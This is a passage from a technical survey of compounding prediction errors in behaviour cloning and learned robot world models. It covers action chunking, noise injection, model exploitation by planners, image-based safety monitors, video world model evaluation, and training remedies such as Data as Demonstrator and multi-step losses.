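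Every relevant demonstration starts with x at zero. In both systems the expert subtracts 0.75y from the first number, which keeps x at zero, and the recordings are the same. A learner that copies this action also removes y's pull on x, which kept x under control in system A. The learner must now correct x by adding some multiple of x, but it can't learn which multiple from the demonstrations because x was always zero in them.

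| Multiple of x that the learner adds | Growth factor for x in A | Growth factor for x in B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (the expert for A) | 0 | −2.375 |
| 0.875 (the expert for B) | 2.375 | 0 |
| −0.3125 (best compromise) | 1.19 | −1.19 |

System A needs a multiple between −2.5 and −0.5, and system B needs one between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges do not overlap, so any single choice destabilises at least one system. With the best compromise, an error of 0.001 in x grows to about 5 in 50 steps. The learner could avoid this instability by doing nothing, since both systems are stable without control, but then it would fail to imitate the expert on y.

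So far, x starts at zero and would stay there, so Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of starting states, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that no learner can fit perfectly from finite data. The small error in the fit pushes x away from zero, and the instability makes that deviation grow.

This would not work if the learner knew the system's equations, because it could then reject any policy that made the system unstable. In terms of the Lipschitz bound, a learned policy with low error on held-out demonstrations can still make the system amplify errors, even if the system contracts them both on its own and under the expert's control.

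Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their hard case. As training went on, the cloned policy's error fell on held-out data but rose in operation. Purely random actions did better over time than every learned policy, because the system's own stability damped their effects. The score measured only how far the state strayed in one direction, so we can learn little from this comparison about useful work. It does show that the error grew because of the policy's feedback and not because of the system itself.

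### Exceptions to the exponential bound

The first exception is that ordinary behaviour cloning works when the expert's states are well spread, meaning that they cover a region smoothly in every direction instead of lying on a thin line. In the example, demonstrations with x slightly off zero would have shown which correction each system needs. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with such data the cost exceeds the training error by a factor that grows only in proportion to H, even if the system would be unstable without the expert.

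The second exception applies to policies that alternate between corrections or have memory. Consider a system that multiplies its state by either 1.5 or −1.5, where the learner does not know the sign. A smooth rule that depends only on the current state fails for one sign or the other. A rule that alternates between the two possible corrections applies the right one within two steps. If the wrong correction comes first, it turns an error of 0.01 into one of 0.03, and the opposite correction at the next step removes the error completely. A policy with memory can also find the right correction by trying an action and observing the result.

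Choosing the correction at random also works most of the time. Each step has an even chance of removing the error or tripling it, so the average error grows by half at every step. After ten steps the error survives in only about one run in a thousand, but in that run it has grown by a factor of 59,000. The policy would therefore satisfy an engineer who counts successful runs, but not one who has to bound the worst outcome.

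Diffusion policies, which produce actions by removing noise in stages, can randomise in ways that depend on the state. In the simulation they did better than plain cloning, and better still when they executed several actions at a time. The exponential growth then disappeared.

### Action chunking and noise injection

Robot builders were already using action chunking, in which the robot executes several predicted actions before it takes a new observation. They usually explained that this limits compounding errors, though it also lets the robot keep moving while a large network computes. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking can stop errors from compounding. If the system is stable in open loop and the chunks are long enough, the squared error over a whole run is at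 most a constant multiple of the squared error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

Feedback from an imperfect policy causes the problem, and there is no feedback during a chunk. While the robot carries out its fixed plan, the system's own stability shrinks the deviation. When the policy next observes the state, its reaction may enlarge what is left. As a simplified example, suppose that deviations shrink by a fifth at each step and that a reaction can enlarge them by at most a factor of five. After eight steps a deviation is down to 17% of its original size, so even a fivefold enlargement leaves it smaller than it was at the start. If a reaction could enlarge deviations by a factor of 50, the chunk would need 18 steps, so the required length grows slowly as reactions get worse.

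The guarantee depends on executing the chunk, so it does not cover a policy that predicts eight actions, carries out one and then predicts again. The theorem also requires the learned policy to be stable under the dynamics it implicitly assumes, although those dynamics need not be accurate.

Robot arms are often open-loop stable because a fast low-level controller usually tracks the positions that the policy commands. A machine that has to balance is not open-loop stable, so a long chunk of actions is dangerous. Long chunks also delay a stable system's response to new observations. For example, a car that carries out a 0.6-second chunk at 20 metres per second travels 12 metres before it can respond.

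For systems that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. In some demonstrations, they add random noise to the expert's actions, so that the system strays a little and the expert has to bring it back. They record the action the expert intended, without the noise. As in DAgger, the training data includes recoveries, but they collect it only once and never have to run the learner's policy.

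The noise is useful because the system amplifies it. Random pushes spread the states furthest in the directions where disturbances grow most, which are also the directions where a learner's errors would grow. The noise therefore provides examples where the learner most needs them, and nobody has to work out those directions. Some demonstrations must still be free of noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner trained only on noisy runs can have an error that remains however accurate it is on those runs, because the noise shifts the whole trajectory away from the expert's usual path.

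This method makes its own stability assumption, that disturbances die out under the expert's control. It also requires the system and the expert to respond smoothly. On a simulated running robot, the method with large enough noise performed as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than DAgger. Falls do no damage in simulation, but on a real vehicle, the need to keep the demonstrations safe would limit how much noise anyone could add.

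### Does chunking help for this reason in practice?

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that executing long chunks usually helps for a different reason. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, while human demonstrators remember what they have been doing. If a person pauses for a second before gripping a part, a policy's input from the last fifth of a second doesn't show whether the pause has just begun or should be over, so the policy may wait forever. Executing a long chunk carries it past the pause.

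To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies on a simulated furniture task, in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into the top. Each policy predicted 15 actions, and the robot executed between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation. With human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate number of actions. With a scripted expert whose actions depended only on information available to the policy, success was highest when the robot took a new observation after every action. When the script included hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements, success again peaked at an intermediate number. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between human and scripted experts.

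They then looked for the effect of compounding errors. With only 100 demonstrations from the scripted expert, executing four actions at a time worked best, even though nothing was hidden from the policy. The compounding explanation predicts this when data are scarce. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, adding data shifted the advantage only slightly towards executing fewer actions at a time.

In the HG-DAgger variant, a person marks where each failed run went wrong and the expert supplies a correction from that point. Three rounds of this also produced a slight shift for the scripted expert, but none for the expert with hidden behaviour. Noise injection raised success in some settings without clearly favouring shorter execution, but Zeng and colleagues list several confounding factors and do not treat this as a clean test.

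Giving the policy a longer memory worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations that included hidden behaviour, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, against 90.6% for the best policy with two frames. Longer memory and shorter execution also gave the best results on two real tasks, with 18 successes against 15 for dispensing a single pill and 17 against 16 for sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. These differences are inconclusive because each count comes from only 20 trials.

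The two groups do disagree about one kind of experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that longer execution helped on a simulated tool-hanging task, even though the policy could see the full state and the expert had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training set was small, or because discarding the expert's failed runs, about 30% of the total, made the remaining demonstrations depend on history after all. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but the first fits their own result with 100 demonstrations.

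This disagreement does not refute the theorems. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors can grow exponentially for some problems and simple policies, but such growth could still be rare in furniture assembly or absent from Foster and colleagues' walker. Zeng and colleagues also used diffusion policies, which the strongest of the lower bounds for stable systems does not cover. They measured compounding only indirectly, by testing which execution length works best. HG-DAgger corrected missed insertions and other basic failures without changing the best execution length much, so the policy's own errors may still have been reducing its success rate at every length. Since the task length stayed the same, the experiments cannot show how those errors grow with the horizon.

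## Experiments on learned dynamics and world models

In theory, the same one-step error can be harmless or ruinous, depending on the system. Lambert and colleagues tested this by keeping the learning method fixed and varying the eigenvalues of small linear systems.

### One method, many systems

The state consisted of three numbers, which changed at each step through a matrix transformation, a random action between −1 and 1, and noise of up to 0.01. The matrix had three equal eigenvalues, whose value Lambert and colleagues varied from 0.01 to just above 1. For each value, they trained neural networks on 100 trajectories, then ran rollouts using the recorded actions from 100 other trajectories and measured the squared error at every step.

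With eigenvalues well below 1, the error fell over the first few steps and then stayed level instead of compounding. The curves for eigenvalues below 0.25 were almost the same. As the eigenvalues approached 1, the error climbed quickly, and above 1 it diverged too fast to plot.

This agrees with the theory, but the flat error curves are less reassuring than they look. Every trajectory had its own randomly drawn matrix entries and action effects, so no network could learn how a particular system would respond to an action. When Lambert and colleagues removed the effect of the actions, the error fell by a factor of about 100. A model that predicts zero at every step did about as well as the networks, so a flat error curve may only mean that the prediction and the real state have both settled near zero. Lambert and colleagues note that errors mostly level off when the predictions are already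 useless for control.

Instability also made the training data harder to learn from. The values the network had to predict had an average size of 0.03 at an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 200 at 1, and about 700,000 at 1.1. Rescaling such a wide range squeezes small differences together, so the one-step predictions may be worse even before the network receives its own output. The experiment shows that prediction fails near instability, but it does not separate poor one-step learning from the amplification of errors.

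The other factors mattered less. More noise raised the error without making it grow faster from step to step. Ten training trajectories worked almost as well as 100, and much smaller or larger networks made little difference, though the systems were very simple.

To test the effect of dimension, Lambert and colleagues kept the eigenvalues at 0.5 and enlarged the state from 3 numbers to 9, 27 and 81. The error grew much faster in the larger systems because each number depended on many others, so a single step could enlarge an error far more before it died out. When they limited the matrix entries to keep this effect at its three-number level, the larger systems had somewhat higher error, but it grew no faster. An engineer who checks only the eigenvalues of a large system could therefore miss a serious short-term error.

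### From linear systems to robots

Lambert and colleagues then tested models on three simulated robots. Cartpole balances a pole on a moving cart, Quadrotor keeps a small drone level, and Reacher moves the tip of an arm to a random point. The error curves were similar for Cartpole and Quadrotor but different for Reacher. No type of model was the most accurate on all three robots, so a model's accuracy on one robot is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. On Reacher, replacing each joint angle with its sine and cosine reduced the error, although it enlarged the state from 10 numbers to 15. The sine and cosine change smoothly as a joint turns, whereas the angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0.

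The experiments also used recordings from real machines, a 27-gram quadrotor and a walking four-legged robot. Most of the quadrotor flights lasted between one and five seconds and ended in a loss of control or a collision. Over the same number of steps, predictions were better with data recorded at a lower rate, even though each step covered more time. At a lower rate, the robot moves far enough between measurements for the change to stand out from the sensor noise. A horizon of 30 steps is therefore hard to interpret unless the length of a step is also given.

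In all these tests, the model received the actions the robot had taken. When a policy instead chose actions based on the predicted states, the error rose about tenfold on each simulated robot. A wrong prediction led to a different action, which moved the next prediction further from the recording. A planner that scores fixed action sequences avoids this feedback, but a policy that trains inside a world model does not.

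Later work found another way that tests on recorded data can overstate a model's accuracy. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023), in *Live in the Moment*, studied a method that alternates between improving a model and improving a policy. On simulated robots, the model's one-step error was higher on 1,000 fresh samples from the current policy than on data from all past policies. Training the model to convergence on all the stored data barely helped, so too little training was not the cause. The current policy reached states and took actions that earlier policies rarely produced. Wang and colleagues propose giving more weight to data from past policies that act like the current one.

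### Model exploitation

A planner's search can make this problem much worse by favouring plans whose value the model overestimates. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen even if the model's errors average to zero.

Suppose a robot uses a learned model to compare 100 ways of passing a person. Eighty are familiar manoeuvres that would actually leave 50 cm of clearance, and the model's errors in predicting clearance for these have a standard deviation of 5 cm. The other twenty are unusual and would actually leave only 30 cm. The training data contain few similar cases, so the errors for these have a standard deviation of 30 cm. All the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

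The highest predicted clearance is typically about 62 cm among the familiar plans and about 86 cm among the unusual ones. If the robot picks the plan with the most predicted clearance, it picks an unusual one about 95% of the time and passes the person at 30 cm. Searching ten times as many plans of each kind raises the chosen plan's predicted clearance to about 112 cm, but its real clearance is still 30 cm.

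If the planner subtracted two standard deviations from every prediction, it would choose an unusual plan only about 6% of the time, assuming the model's uncertainty estimates are right. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about the plans that a search selects. They also distinguish a model whose uncertainty estimates don't reflect its error from a planner that doesn't use correct estimates. Either fault can lead to the same accident, but better calibration would fix only the first.

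### Objective mismatch

Even without a search, a model with a better test score can produce worse control. Engineers often score models by likelihood, the probability the model assigned to the next states that actually occurred. In 2020, Nathan Lambert, Brandon Amos, Omry Yadan and Roberto Calandra called this problem objective mismatch. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Lambert and colleagues found that one-step likelihood does not always correlate with control performance.

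Averaging errors over the whole dataset explains part of this. Suppose 99% of a car's recordings show steady cruising and 1% show emergency braking. Model A is off by 0.1 metres per second when cruising and by 1 when braking. Model B is off by 0.2 in both cases. Model A scores better on the whole dataset, with a mean squared error of about 0.02 against 0.04, but it is more dangerous because its error during emergency braking is five times as large.

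Wang and colleagues suggest looking for "decision-critical" errors, which change a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks as safest or whether a plan counts as feasible. A large error in the colour of the sky doesn't change any decision, but a ten-centimetre error in the position of a kerb might. The drawback is that the measure depends on the planner and the set of plans it considers, so engineers have to repeat the test when either changes.

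### Judging safety from predicted images

A safety monitor for a camera-driven machine has to predict from images alone whether the machine will become unsafe. It can do this directly from recent images, or it can predict future images and then judge whether those are safe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) compared the two approaches on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart pole and a small real car with a camera. The racing car was safe if it was on the track, the cart pole if its pole was within 6 degrees of upright, and the real car if it stayed in the right-hand lane.

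They expected direct predictors to do well at short horizons but lose at long ones, because a direct predictor never learns how the scene evolves. They trained four networks of each kind. The table gives the highest F1 score in each group. F1 combines the share of "safe" verdicts that were correct with the share of safe cases the predictor recognised, and 100 is perfect.

| System | Steps ahead | Best direct predictor | Best predictor that forecasts first |
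|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.0 | 94.6 |
| Racing car | 120 | 80.9 | 89.4 |
| Racing car | 180 | 75.1 | 79.0 |
| Cart pole | 10 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Cart pole | 20 | 94.5 | 99.1 |
| Cart pole | 30 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Real car | 30 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| Real car | 60 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Real car | 90 | 77.2 | 77.2 |

Mao and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that forecasting first works better at long horizons. The best forecasting network clearly beat the direct predictors on the racing car, but its lead was smallest at the longest horizon, and on the other two systems the two approaches tied at that horizon. Another forecasting network's score on the racing car fell from 90 to 62 as the horizon grew, below every direct predictor. The comparison also isn't a clean test of compounding errors, because the forecasting networks map a window of past states to a window of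 future ones and need not feed each prediction back in.

For safety, the more important figure is how often a predictor labels an unsafe situation safe. At the longest horizon, a forecasting network had the lowest rate on all three systems, at 34% for the racing car, 28% for the cart pole and 37% for the real car. A monitor that misses this many unsafe situations could not be the only protection.

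Some of the errors came from the classifier that labelled images as safe or unsafe. Mao and colleagues trained it on real camera images, where it was almost always right. They then tested it on 500 hand-labelled predicted images that had drifted far from normal ones. The share of unsafe images that it classified as safe rose from 0.4% to 53% on the racing car, from 0.5% to 22% on the cart pole, and from 3% to 18% on the real car.

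Their remedy needs no new labels. They make several altered copies of each predicted image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjust the judge until its answers are confident and consistent across the copies. The racing-car figure fell from 53% to 7%, but the cart-pole figure fell only from 22% to 17%. The method helps when the judge makes errors because an image is blurred or distorted, but not when the image is sharp and shows a future that won't happen.

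Mao and colleagues also argue for predicting a probability of safety instead of a yes or no. The networks' raw probabilities were often overconfident, so the researchers adjusted them using separate data. This reduced the average gap between predicted and actual safety rates from 14 percentage points to 1 for a direct predictor forecasting 180 steps ahead on the racing car. They then used conformal prediction, which sets error margins from held-out data, to bound the remaining gap within groups of similar predictions. The margins averaged between 4 and 9 percentage points and held in at least 96% of tests on each system. They apply only to group averages on data similar to the recordings, so they don't cover a single drive down an unfamiliar road.

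### Drift in robot video models

World models for robots now often predict video, and researchers use them to test policies because real trials are slow. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite one evaluation in which 2,500 robot trials took 100 hours of human work. They measured how several video models drift over 40 seconds when each model generates ten frames at a time, continuing from its own earlier clips.

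One of their measures, PSNR, compares predicted and real pixels in decibels. Higher is better, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared pixel error. Another, FVD, compares the appearance and motion of the set of predicted clips with those of a set of real clips, and lower is better.

| Video model | PSNR, 0–8 s | PSNR, 8–16 s | PSNR, 32–40 s | FVD, 0–8 s | FVD, 32–40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
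| SVD | 14.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 174 | 444 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 10.1 | 169 | 300 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 203 | 290 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 197 | 321 |
| Wan 2.1 with memory | 19.8 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 35 | 98 |

In the first eight seconds, the four models without memory had almost the same pixel error, so a test on short clips would not have shown most of the differences between them. SVD's squared pixel error then grew about fivefold, mostly before 16 seconds. After that it hardly changed, like the level errors in the linear systems, because the predictions had already lost most of their accuracy.

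The version with memory permanently keeps the first frame, along with records of the recent and more distant past. Its last eight seconds were closer to the real video than the first eight seconds of any other version. Some of that advantage may come from the parts of the scene that never move, since a stored first frame preserves them whether or not the model follows the robot's actions. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with measures of visual stability, on which a completely still video scores well even though it shows no response to the robot's actions.

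To find measures that do matter, they collected 324,000 short segments from over 100 teams in a public competition and chained them into full episodes of 20 to 30 segments. People scored each episode from 0 to 3, giving two points for a correct task outcome and one for good image quality. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with this score, so models with steadier backgrounds tended to score worse. Measures of visual fidelity had the highest correlation as a group, 0.78, partly because the score itself includes image quality.

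They also trained a vision-language model to do the scoring from video and text. It matched the human score exactly in 88% of cases and came within one point in 99%. But a one-point difference can be a disagreement about whether the robot succeeded, because a score of 2 means a correct outcome with poor images and a score of 1 means a wrong outcome with good images.

### Policy rankings inside a world model

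If a world model ranks policies correctly, developers can use it to choose among them even when its videos are imperfect. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), researchers usually report two metrics. Pearson correlation measures how closely predicted and real success rates follow a straight line. Rank violation measures how often the model puts pairs of policies in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose real success rates differ more.

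*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reported very good results on these measures, with a correlation of 0.983 and a rank violation of 0.002 across six policies compared over 90 matched sessions each. But GPT-5 judged success from the videos, and the world model received the actions from each policy's session and only had to predict their results. The policy therefore never had to respond to a wrong image, the feedback that raised the error tenfold in Lambert and colleagues' simulations.

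*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies that responded to predicted images, running them for 40 frames at a time on 17 tasks inside five world models. When each prediction used only two denoising stages, the policy Octo ranked above OpenVLA in the models trained only to reconstruct images, the reverse of their order on real robots. The two models that also learned how images change over time kept the real order. A developer who cut the denoising to save time could therefore choose the worse policy.

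*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 20 trials give a success rate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so some of the disagreement may come from noise in the real tests. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used only five real trials per task and policy, which makes this noise worse.

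A world model can also rank policies correctly while dangerously overestimating their success rates. Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and the model predicts 80%, 90% and 100%. The correlation is perfect, but the model predicts no failures for a policy that fails 20% of the time.

Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* made the tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested models on 240 action sequences from four policies, using a conventional simulator to determine the true outcomes. The baseline models often showed the robot completing a task after it had missed its grasp. The line fitted to their results gives a policy that always fails a predicted success rate of about 9%. Further training on what happens under alternative actions reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1 and nearly removed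 the bias.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Developers who keep the policies that score best inside the model and train them further there are running the same kind of search as the robot with its 100 plans, so good agreement on an initial set of policies may not last.

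### Physical tests and rare errors

Much of this evidence comes from simulators. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 163 works up to September 2026 and separates results about predictions, plans, executed behaviour and continued operation. Some experiments did use real hardware, including a radio-controlled car with a safety filter and a robot that learned to recover near obstacles. On a real quadcopter, a monitor detected unexpected forces by comparing a world model's predictions with what happened. The experiment did not show that the warning came early enough to prevent a crash.

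Wang and colleagues found few studies that trace an error from a prediction to its physical consequence. Tests on real robots often record the final behaviour without the intermediate predictions and commands, so nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or a correct command arrived late. Wang and colleagues selected works for their relevance to particular claims rather than surveying the whole field, so we can't use their review to estimate what share of the field's work has been tested on physical machines. But the review gives little evidence that good results in simulation have already led to safe operation.

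Longer tests and more hardware would not solve the problem of rare errors. Lambert and colleagues plot the median error and the 65th and 95th percentiles, so the five worst of their 100 test trajectories lie above the highest curve. The ranking studies count task successes, so dropping a banana and hitting a bystander would both be recorded simply as failures.

Average error can hide such cases. Suppose one model is off by 1 cm in each of 10,000 predictions, while another is exact in all but ten and off by 10 metres in those. Both have an average error of 1 cm. A random check of 500 predictions would miss all ten of the large errors about 60% of the time. A planner looking for the shortest route past an obstacle may find these errors much sooner if they remove the obstacle from the model's predictions.

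## Methods that reduce compounding, and how they compare

A one-step model trains on real states, but in a rollout it receives its own predictions. One remedy is to add predicted states to the training data, so that the model learns to predict from them.

### Data as Demonstrator

DAgger reduces compounding errors in a driving policy cloned from an expert by asking the expert how to steer from states the policy reaches, such as half a metre off centre. A predictive model has no such expert to ask. Someone would have to put the real system into the predicted state and observe what it did next. This is dangerous if the model predicts an upside-down helicopter, and impossible if it predicts that the weight on a rigid pendulum has left the circle the rod holds it to.

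Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, take the corrections from the existing recordings instead. Their method, Data as Demonstrator, first trains an ordinary one-step model. It then runs the model from the first state of each recorded trajectory and pairs each predicted state with the recorded state one step later. It adds these pairs to the training data, retrains the model on all of it, and repeats the cycle. The final model is the version with the lowest error on separate validation trajectories.

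The braking car from the first section gives an example of such a pair. After one second, the model predicts a position of 20 metres and a speed of 15.5 metres per second, but the true speed is 16. One second later, the recorded car is at 36 metres, moving at 12 metres per second. The new training example therefore pairs the predicted state of 20 metres and 15.5 metres per second with the recorded next state of 36 metres and 12 metres per second. This pulls the rollout back to the recorded path, but the example is physically wrong, because a real car in the predicted state would reach 35.5 metres and a speed of 11.5 metres per second. The example also contradicts the model's rule for position, which was correct.

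Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues show in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* that after enough rounds of the method, one of the models has an error on its own rollouts close to that of the best single model for all the collected data. If the false examples contradict each other so badly that no model fits them, even the best model is poor, so this guarantee is weak.

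They tested the method on linear models of a simulated cartpole and of a real slot car on a track. On the cartpole, it cut the typical error over 300 steps by about a quarter. For one slot-car recording, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.03, on a scale where position runs from 0 to 1. This gain was large because retraining repaired a model that was wrongly unstable. The ordinary model had an eigenvalue of 1.0122, which multiplies an error by 38 over 300 steps, while the retrained model had 0.9986, which shrinks it by a third. On a second slot-car recording, the gain was only 9%, and the ordinary model was better at some horizons.

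The method needs no new measurements and works with any type of model, including those without usable gradients, but it requires several rounds of rollouts and retraining. *New Results on Multi-Step Traffic Flow Prediction* (2018) gives the model an extra input, the number of steps already predicted, because a prediction ten steps into a rollout usually needs a larger correction than one at the start. In the car example, the model could then treat a measured 15.5 and a predicted 15.5 differently.

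A model trained to correct its own errors may mislead a planner. Suppose every recording shows a well-balanced pole, and a rollout drifts to a tilt of two degrees. Data as Demonstrator trains the model to predict an upright pole one step later, although a real pole would tilt further under the same action. A planner using this model could conclude that small tilts correct themselves. This need not happen in practice. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to systems with control inputs and reports good results with several kinds of controller, on simulated benchmarks and physical robots. But if the problem did occur, measuring error along recorded trajectories would not reveal it.

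### Scheduled sampling and self forcing

In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google proposed a similar idea, called scheduled sampling, for models that generate text. Ordinary training gives the model the true previous word at every position. Scheduled sampling randomly replaces some of these words with words drawn from the model, but the target is still the next word of the recorded sentence. Training starts with true words only and gradually raises the share drawn from the model.

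Ferenc Huszár objected in the same year that this objective is inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data its best solution is a wrong model. In the amber light example, the driver brakes and stops before the junction in half of the recordings, and accelerates through it in the other half. If training always uses the model's own draw for the first step, then when the model draws "brakes", the driver in the recording is accelerating half the time, and the target is then "through the junction". The model learns that a braking car goes through the junction half the time. If training uses the true first step in half of the cases, the model still learns that a braking car goes through a quarter of the time.

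Data as Demonstrator avoids part of this problem when it feeds back mean predictions. In a linear system with random disturbances, the recorded next state is on average the right target for the mean, so a correct model still fits the data best. The mean is not useful for predicting a driver who either brakes or accelerates, for the reason given in the first section.

*Self Forcing* (2025), by Xun Huang and colleagues, trains a video model without the mismatched pairs. During training, the model generates a whole clip, each frame from its own earlier frames. The method then compares the distribution of generated clips with that of real ones, so no frame has to match a particular recording. A braking car that stops and an accelerating car that drives through are both acceptable, but a braking car that drives through is not. Generating full clips in training takes a lot of computation, so the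 method uses only a few denoising steps per frame and cuts off most of the gradient calculation. Huang and colleagues report generating video in real time on a single graphics processor, with quality equal to or better than that of much slower models.

The method trains on clips a few seconds long, so it does not prepare the model for the drift in longer videos. It can also miss errors that matter for control. If the comparison ignores the actions, a set of clips can look right as a whole even when the car in them responds too weakly to the brake.

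### Losses over several steps

A more direct approach is to score the model on its rollouts. For a linear system, ordinary training uses a standard formula to find the matrix A that best predicts each state from the one before. Training with a multi-step loss means finding the A whose powers A, A², A³ and so on best predict all later states from the first. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that this problem is non-convex, so a search can settle on a solution that is only locally best. For example, if a system's state stays at 1, a model that multiplies by 1 and a model that multiplies by −1 both predict the state after two steps perfectly.

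Engineers train neural networks on rollouts using backpropagation through time. They run the rollout, measure the error and work backwards through every step to calculate how each parameter contributed. Going back through a step multiplies the gradient by that step's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives), so gradients grow or shrink just as prediction errors do. If a model multiplies its state by a at each step, the sensitivity of the hundredth state to a is 100·a⁹⁹ times the starting state. This is about 0.003 for a = 0.9 and 1.25 million for a = 1.1. Training on long rollouts is therefore hardest for unstable systems, where it is most needed. The computer must also store every intermediate result, so memory use grows with the horizon. Developers of some weather models accept the extra memory use for a small number of steps.

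Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model*, use a looser comparison. They run the model and the real environment with the same actions, use a recurrent network to compress each sequence into one list of numbers, and penalise the distance between the two lists. This allows the model to be wrong about individual states if it has the overall course right. They report better policies on seven simulated control tasks and four Atari games. The penalty also changes the policy, so some of the agreement may come from more predictable behaviour rather than a better model.

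### Noise on the inputs

The easiest remedy is to add small random errors to the inputs during training and keep the clean next state as the target. It needs no rollouts and adds only one setting, the amount of noise. Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at DeepMind used input noise in 2020 for a learned simulator of water, sand and other materials. Rollouts were most accurate at an intermediate noise level, although noise made the one-step predictions worse.

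A one-number system shows what the noise does. Suppose the real system multiplies its state by a, the recorded states have variance s², and the added noise has variance σ². The best-fitting model then multiplies by

a · s² / (s² + σ²)

The noise makes the input less reliable, so the fit gives it less weight. With a = 1.05, s = 1 and σ = 0.3, the learned factor is 0.96. Rollouts from this model never explode, but the model is stable while the real system is unstable. The noise that Zhang and colleagues add to an expert's actions doesn't cause this error, because the real system responds to the disturbance and its response is recorded. Here nobody observes what the real system would do from the disturbed state.

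### Predicting several steps at once

All these methods still feed predictions back into the model as inputs. A direct multi-step predictor instead takes the measured state and the next H actions, and returns the state H steps later. Engineers usually fit one predictor for each step up to the horizon. Errors don't compound because no prediction becomes an input, but the predictor has much more to learn. *Learning Accurate Long term Dynamics for Model based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a similar approach that predicts whole trajectories. Its model takes a few parameters that describe the controller instead of a long list of actions, which keeps the input small.

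The chunk-wise world model of Song and colleagues takes a compressed state and H actions and predicts the next H states in a single call. A one-step model needs H calls, which can't run in parallel because each depends on the last. The gradient also passes through one prediction instead of H, which avoids backpropagation through time. On 19 simulated humanoid tasks with 61 control inputs, their method had the best average performance of those they compared, and they used it to make a real four-legged robot walk on two legs. The model, policy and training objective all differ from those of the other methods, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing compounding error.

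When direct prediction uses a separate predictor for each time step, samples that are plausible individually can combine into a path that no real car follows. For example, the sample for two seconds ahead may put the car behind the junction line because it braked, while the sample for three seconds ahead puts it beyond the junction because it accelerated. A chunk-wise model can avoid this only if it samples all the states in a chunk jointly. Beyond its trained horizon, it still has to feed its own output back in, but predicting a hundred steps in chunks of ten takes ten calls instead of a hundred.

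### One-step against direct prediction

The best controlled comparison is for linear systems. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Imperfect Models*, compared one-step and direct predictors, and they extended the analysis in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026). The true system is stable, receives random actions and random jolts, and produces one recording of N steps. They fit three predictors to it:

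- A one-step model, fitted to one-step errors and rolled out H times.
- A direct predictor, with a separate linear formula for each of the H future steps.
- An intermediate predictor, which is a one-step model fitted to its errors over all H steps.

Somalwar and colleagues prove that, if the recording includes the full state and there is enough data, the one-step model's error is no larger than the intermediate predictor's, which is no larger than the direct predictor's. All three errors shrink in proportion to 1/N, so the predictors differ in how much data they need to reach a given accuracy.

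Part of the reason is the number of coefficients each model has to estimate. In ordinary least-squares fitting, each coefficient estimated from noisy data adds about the same amount of error. For a system with two state numbers, one action and a horizon of five, the one-step model has 6 coefficients, which it reuses at every step, while the direct predictor has 70. Each of the direct predictor's formulas includes all five actions, even those that come too late to affect the state it predicts. The true coefficients for those later actions are zero, but they still have to be estimated from the data. In general, the error from the action coefficients is proportional to the number of action inputs for the one-step model and to H times that number for the direct predictor, which accounts for the extra factor of H.

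Their formulas simplify if the state is a single number equal to the last action plus a random jolt, and the action and the jolt each have variance 1. The avoidable squared error over the whole horizon is then (1.5H + 0.5)/N for the one-step model and (H² + H)/N for the direct predictor. The table shows this error for N = 1,000 as a percentage of the unavoidable error from the jolts.

| Horizon | One-step model | Direct predictor |
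|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.60% |
| 20 | 0.15% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 0.15% | 5.1% |

With 1,000 recorded steps, neither error matters much. With 100, the percentages are roughly ten times as large, and the direct predictor's 50-step forecasts are noticeably worse.

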